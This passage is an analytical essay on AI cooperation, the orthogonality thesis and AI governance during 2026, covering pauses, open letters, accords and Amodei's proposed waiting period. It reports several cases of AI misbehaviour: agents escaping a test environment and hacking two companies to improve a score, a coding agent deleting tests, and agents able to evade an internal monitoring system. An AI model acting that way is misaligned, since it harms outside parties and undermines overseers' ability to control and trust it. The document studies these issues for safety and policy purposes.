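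Having the programmers review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling all eight that each was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Petrov had a similar role in 1983, because judging the alarm was his job and he had the authority to reject it.

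### Can a very intelligent agent have any goal?

The sepsis teams meant well, but a highly intelligent agent might not care about the group at all. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, something the agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and moving along one doesn't change your position on the other.

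The reasoning behind Bostrom's claim is that an agent can use intelligence to work out what is true and what would work, but it needs a goal to prefer one result to another. A doctor and a torturer can both use precise knowledge of what would hurt someone. Bostrom claims only that intelligent systems could have terrible goals, not that they probably will.

One reply is that intelligence brings moral insight. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that people who start reasoning about how to justify their actions to others find it hard to consider only their own family or tribe, because from an impartial viewpoint their own interests matter no more than anyone else's. But someone can follow this argument and remain unmoved. Bostrom adds that even if full rationality included moral motivation, engineers might build a system that lacked it but still excelled at prediction and planning,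 which is all he means by intelligence.

A more modest reply is that intelligent agents will cooperate because it benefits them. There is decent evidence for this in people. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted volunteers into two groups by scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Both groups started with similar levels of cooperation, which rose in the higher-scoring group and fell in the other. But when the games were likely to end soon, cooperation declined in both.

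This kind of prudence lasts only as long as the other side can reward or punish. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the tenth round shows how suddenly it can end. It would protect people poorly if an AI became so powerful that it no longer needed anything from them.

Affonso's results are relevant to a weaker version of the claim, though no experiment on today's models can settle it for every possible mind. The 25 models had broadly similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates differed almost fiftyfold. Training therefore seems able to set a current model's cooperativeness fairly independently of its strategic skill. However, larger models from the same company often cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%. Greater ability may have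 made the larger models more cooperative, or the companies may have trained their best models differently.

### Is wisdom just more intelligence?

When clever agents do foolish or terrible things, people often say the agents lack wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) defines intelligence in AI systems as finding the best way to reach a goal, and wisdom as asking whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. A wise system would consider how far ahead to look, whom its actions affect and what it could never undo.

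Chang takes seriously the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do this anyway, since ignoring the long term or making enemies would interfere with almost any goal. He replies that an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible could foresee every consequence and still turn the world into paperclips. He also points out that chatbots have become far more capable but still flatter their users.

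Chatbots' flattery is weak evidence, because companies have often trained them on ratings from users who like being flattered. The paperclip argument is better, but it assumes that intelligence only ever accepts a goal, which the objection partly contradicts.

It may be more useful to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had foreseen the result. In one of Chang's examples, a coding agent told to clean up a project deletes the tests that showed when the software was broken. If the agent wanted to please its user, better prediction would have been enough to make it keep them. The early GovSim agents that emptied the lake were similar, since they became more careful when told the consequence. Better prediction would not stop the paperclip maker, or a free-rider in a single-round game, because each gets what it wants.

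Many of the sepsis teams fit neither description. They had enough intelligence and a suitable goal but lacked a clear assignment. Some of their agents saw the danger, and the same model working alone would probably have dealt with it, but in a team they treated it as someone else's task.

Chang also discusses Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. He needed foresight to think of this, and a crew that would keep rowing when he ordered them to untie him.

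## AI governance in 2026: can institutions keep pace?

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began asking governments to restrain them, because they expected competition to make them build AI faster than they could make it safe. Governments were slow to respond. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

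### From June to November

Anthropic launched its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in early June. Days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that a few days earlier, the government had told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to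 trusted partners.

The US government could get a frontier model switched off within hours, but it did this case by case, through export controls. No law specified beforehand the tests a model had to pass.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

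A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet, and the letter committed nobody to one. OpenAI supported the idea in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

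OpenAI paused twice more. Axios reported a two-week halt to some of its training in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That capacity is useful, but OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume.

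Outside evaluators also began working inside the laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

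There is already some evidence that such access helps. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. METR reported in October that an agent could avoid the system in several ways, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, when the tests began. OpenAI closed that gap within months and now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But no law required OpenAI to give the researchers access.

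On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee everything. Trump called it morally binding, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that he told journalists AI firms should police themselves. The accord doesn't set a common test method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

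International agreements were weaker still. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but governments had no obligation to meet that deadline.

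A company could have ignored all of these measures except the government's orders in June. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei published a proposal for that legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, so they should slow down enough to build it well. He had explained in September that he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so there was little to learn from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly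 reduce the risk.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes five rules proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. Amodei wants a law because a single company that drops its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

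The waiting period is the most unusual part. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds the next generation faster. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose building the next model takes 180 days with the help of today's best one, and each new model doubles the speed of research once it is allowed to take part. Older models continue the research while a new one waits. The table gives the day on which a company would finish its third, fifth and seventh new models.

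| Waiting period | Third model | Fifth model | Seventh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 315 | 349 | 357 |
| 14 days | 329 | 377 | 395 |
| 60 days | 375 | 450 | 488 |
| 90 days | 405 | 495 | 540 |

By the seventh model, a 90-day wait has given people six extra months to study what they are building, while a 14-day wait has given them 38 days. But the models still arrive faster and faster. Even with the 90-day wait, the company finishes the sixth and seventh only about three weeks apart, because the older models keep working. If research really sped up like this, a fixed wait would postpone the problem rather than solve it, and the power to extend the wait or block a model would matter much more. (The doubling is invented, and a shortage of chips could slow everything down without any law.)

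Waiting also uses up any lead over competitors. Amodei thinks the American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if China didn't wait, the six months in the last row could use up the whole lead. This is partly why he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. A bigger lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to distrust any offer to slow down together.

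Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a very substantial delay in an industry where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals. Countries face the same problem with emissions, because each would gain by letting the others make the cuts. A law that makes all the laboratories wait would solve the problem among American companies, but not between countries.

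Some politicians think the plan is far too weak. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna responded to the September version by demanding a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies. Congressman Ted Lieu asked whether Anthropic could certify that it would always be able to turn off its models, since evaluators can do little about a model nobody can stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

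### Preparing society for AI

Weyl, Evans and White (2026) argue in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that even perfectly aligned AI could do serious harm in a democracy, economy or legal system that isn't ready for it. AI researchers usually try to fit AI to human values. The paper's remedy, "reverse alignment", is to redesign institutions, norms, skills and rules so that people can use AI safely and share its benefits.

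One concern is that companies will reorganise work faster than people can retrain or find other jobs. Another is that when AI makes text, images and code almost free to produce, the bottleneck becomes the number of people who can tell whether the results are right.

Weyl and colleagues also worry about what AI lets governments do. Investigating somebody used to take a lot of staff time, which stopped officials from pursuing everyone they disliked. AI removes that protection even if no law changes. Weyl and colleagues want governments to keep permanent records of every decision AI helped them make, and want ordinary citizens to have legal AI good enough to challenge those decisions.

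Much of the technology for Weyl and colleagues' proposals already exists. For instance, somebody can use cryptography to prove that they are a real person, or over 18, without revealing who they are. Weyl's group thinks the greatest obstacles to such privacy tools are social and legal. They conclude from history that the main constraint is usually a lack of patient funding and of arrangements that let different groups contribute, rather than a lack of good ideas. If they are right, more intelligence would help less than its defenders expect.

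Historical examples are mixed evidence that institutions can keep pace. At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 countries designed the institutions that steadied the post-war economy, but only after the Depression and during the Second World War. American reformers built antitrust law and independent regulators after decades of industrial abuses. In both cases, people learned from damage that had already happened, which they couldn't do after a disaster that nobody survived. India moved faster with its digital identity system, which covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped hundreds of millions get access to banking. But when the system failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost their food rations and pensions.

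The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks people should change what AI companies build. In Social Europe, he argues that the industry is making a basic mistake by trying to imitate and replace human abilities. He wants AI that does what people can't, so that a nurse can interpret symptoms better or an electrician can find faults faster. He expects markets to favour replacement, so he calls for antitrust action, public investment in AI that supports workers, and rights over the data that AI companies use.

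He has a good reply to those who would automate first and redistribute the gains later. Four decades of digital automation, he says, concentrated the gains at the top and produced disappointing productivity growth. His claim that AI has yet to demonstrate genuine creativity is much harder to defend now that Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. His policy could also slow research, where Jones's model predicts by far the largest gains from automating what people do, though a country could automate drug discovery without replacing its nurses.

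### Wiser people or wiser institutions?

The psychologist Igor Grossmann has noticed that even experts on behaviour find it hard to think about changing institutions. In *A wiser society, one person at a time?* (2026), he describes asking his podcast guests what structural changes would help a community make wiser decisions. They kept suggesting ways to improve individuals instead, such as teaching people to control their emotions or consider other points of view.

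He made a similar mistake himself. When he started his laboratory, he focused on each student's performance. The students began to compete and hid their difficulties from each other, even though the laboratory studied intellectual humility. Repairing this took years of giving people credit for help and criticism, and holding meetings where they could safely discuss half-finished ideas.

Grossmann also uses data to compare individual and structural policies. Nudges are small changes in how people see a choice, such as a reminder or a different default. In trials by major government nudge units, covering 23 million people, they changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Cheap nudges may still be worthwhile, but they can weaken support for better policies. In one experiment, people who had just learned about a nudge towards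 green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax.

Spain is known for its high rate of organ donation, which began to rise when the country put trained transplant coordinators in every hospital. That was a decade after the 1979 law that many people credit, which makes everyone a donor unless they opt out. Similarly, the AI teams in the sepsis experiment did best when one agent was responsible for safety and had the authority to do that job.

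AI companies employ many thoughtful people, and more than a thousand of them signed the July letter. By Grossmann's reasoning, their good intentions matter less than whether someone at each company has the job of stopping a dangerous training run and can't be fired for doing it.

### The trouble with one off switch

Every proposal that lets somebody stop AI gives that person power, which is what worries Verdon most. In the Manifold interview, he argues that a powerful regulator or laboratory attracts people who want power, even if its founders are honest. He calls Amodei a good person but thinks somebody less honest could take over his company. A system with many independent parts can survive losing one to the wrong person, but a system with a single centre cannot.

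He also doubts that a central authority can know enough. Only a little information about thousands of companies can reach the top, so he thinks the top should make only a few simple decisions. He thinks restricting experiments removes the variation that lets a society adapt, and that a worldwide limit on AI would need extreme enforcement because somebody could always keep building in a basement. He expects the United States and China to cheat on any pause agreement because the potential gains are so large.

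Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a related objection to the November plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

The June order makes these objections more convincing. A government department acted on warnings from other companies, including a large one, and people worldwide lost access to two models for more than two weeks. The department may have been right about the danger, but customers had little way to judge. A government could use the same power against a company that had offended it.

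Hsu, the interviewer, suggested in reply that people who fear AI could accept as much variation as possible, provided that the chance of disaster for humanity stays very low. Verdon answered that this isn't possible, because the same unpredictable extremes also produce great breakthroughs. Verdon is partly right, since the trials that keep bad drugs from patients also delay good ones. But people can often prevent one kind of extreme more than the other. When OpenAI cut its training runs off from the live internet, it probably gave up some convenience, but it is hard to think of a scientific breakthrough that depended on its agents being able to hack other companies.

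Verdon's views also leave more room for pacing than his slogan suggests. He says he once wanted no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is important. His example of acceptable control is a central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. A single waiting period for a handful of laboratories is much more like an interest rate than a planned economy. He considers a huge gap in AI power the greatest danger. A laboratory whose AI improved itself without limit could open such a gap, so a rule that slows the leader may protect everyone else. Verdon still thinks no regulation is best until people understand how the technology works.

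The rules could reduce some of the danger by having different people test models and decide whether to block them, letting companies appeal to a court, and requiring the government to publish its reasons. These protections wouldn't stop a government that ignores its courts, but such a government wouldn't need an AI safety law to seize control of a company.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, instead suspects regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his criticism to 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued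 that aircraft and drug regulators take years to approve new products and that China would win while American companies waited. According to Axios, he also called the November plan regulatory capture.

A company doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. Suppose following the rules costs $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 50%. The large company's lawyers would also be present when officials wrote the details. Anthropic already follows some of the rules Amodei proposes, so adopting them would disrupt its competitors more.

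Parts of the plan don't fit this explanation well. The rules are for frontier models, which few start-ups could afford to train. A company using regulation to protect itself would probably want immunity from lawsuits in return, but Amodei would leave companies fully liable. Anthropic also delayed its model while Google released four in seven weeks. None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a rule can be in both a company's interest and the public's.

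The bigger risk may be letting laboratories choose and pay the licensed testers who check their AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave far too many securities top ratings. AI testers could be too lenient for the same reason. A fixed limit of 60 to 90 days would prevent the years of queueing that Sacks fears. But Amodei would also let a qualified agency extend the limit, so Congress would have to say when and for how long.

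### What does delay cost?

Amodei takes the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Verdon thinks AI's potential benefits are so large that nobody can estimate what people would lose by stopping it now.

We can estimate a small part of the tradeoff in slowing AI development. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, and slowing its development by one year would postpone the whole benefit by a year. The delay would then lead to 15 million more deaths. That equals the expected number of deaths from a 0.18% chance of killing everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. So, counting only people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.18 percentage points.

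Whether that seems easy depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimated, a year of safety work would have to remove only about a fiftieth of it to justify the delay. If the risk is 1%, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from all causes, the work would have to remove nearly a fifth. If the risk is 0.1%, even removing all of it wouldn't justify a year's delay on these assumptions.

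The calculation probably overstates the harm of a delay in one respect. If today's models can already design more drugs than hospitals can test, slower progress at the frontier would delay few cures. But a delay helps only if people use the time well. If the laboratories spent a year training the same models more slowly, people would die without any benefit in return.

### Can AI strengthen institutions?

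If institutions are too slow, AI might make them faster and better informed. Weyl and colleagues describe how Taiwan used Pol.is, a program that groups people by their opinions and finds statements that win support across the groups. X's Community Notes similarly shows a correction only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. Weyl and colleagues say these notes roughly halve the resharing of the posts they correct.

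Experiments with language models have also been encouraging. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a model write statements for small groups in Britain discussing divisive political questions. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The advantage is modest, but one model could mediate thousands of groups at once.

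Forecasting improved by more. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024), some of the 991 participants used an assistant based on a leading model of the time, and their predictions were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of people with a weaker assistant. An assistant that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident helped about as much as one that gave good advice, so some of the benefit may have come from talking the question through.

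The same skills can mislead people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government could use AI to find out what its citizens agree on, but it could also use AI to persuade them of its own views.

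These experiments measured opinions and predictions, but not whether any institution made a better decision as a result. In Taiwan, the government paired the software with trained officials in its ministries, whose job was to keep citizens involved from the first proposal to the final service. An institution can ignore even a very accurate map of public opinion if nobody inside it has to respond.

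AI can also help people control AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them, and they can probably try far more escape routes than human staff. Relying on this alone would be risky, because a model whose goal was to escape might not report the best route.

The US Congress had its own experts on new technology in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Weyl and colleagues want legislatures to rebuild such expertise with the help of AI, which could now do much of the analysis cheaply. But the difficulty of analysis wasn't why Congress closed the office, and members would still have to vote for a replacement and then read its reports.
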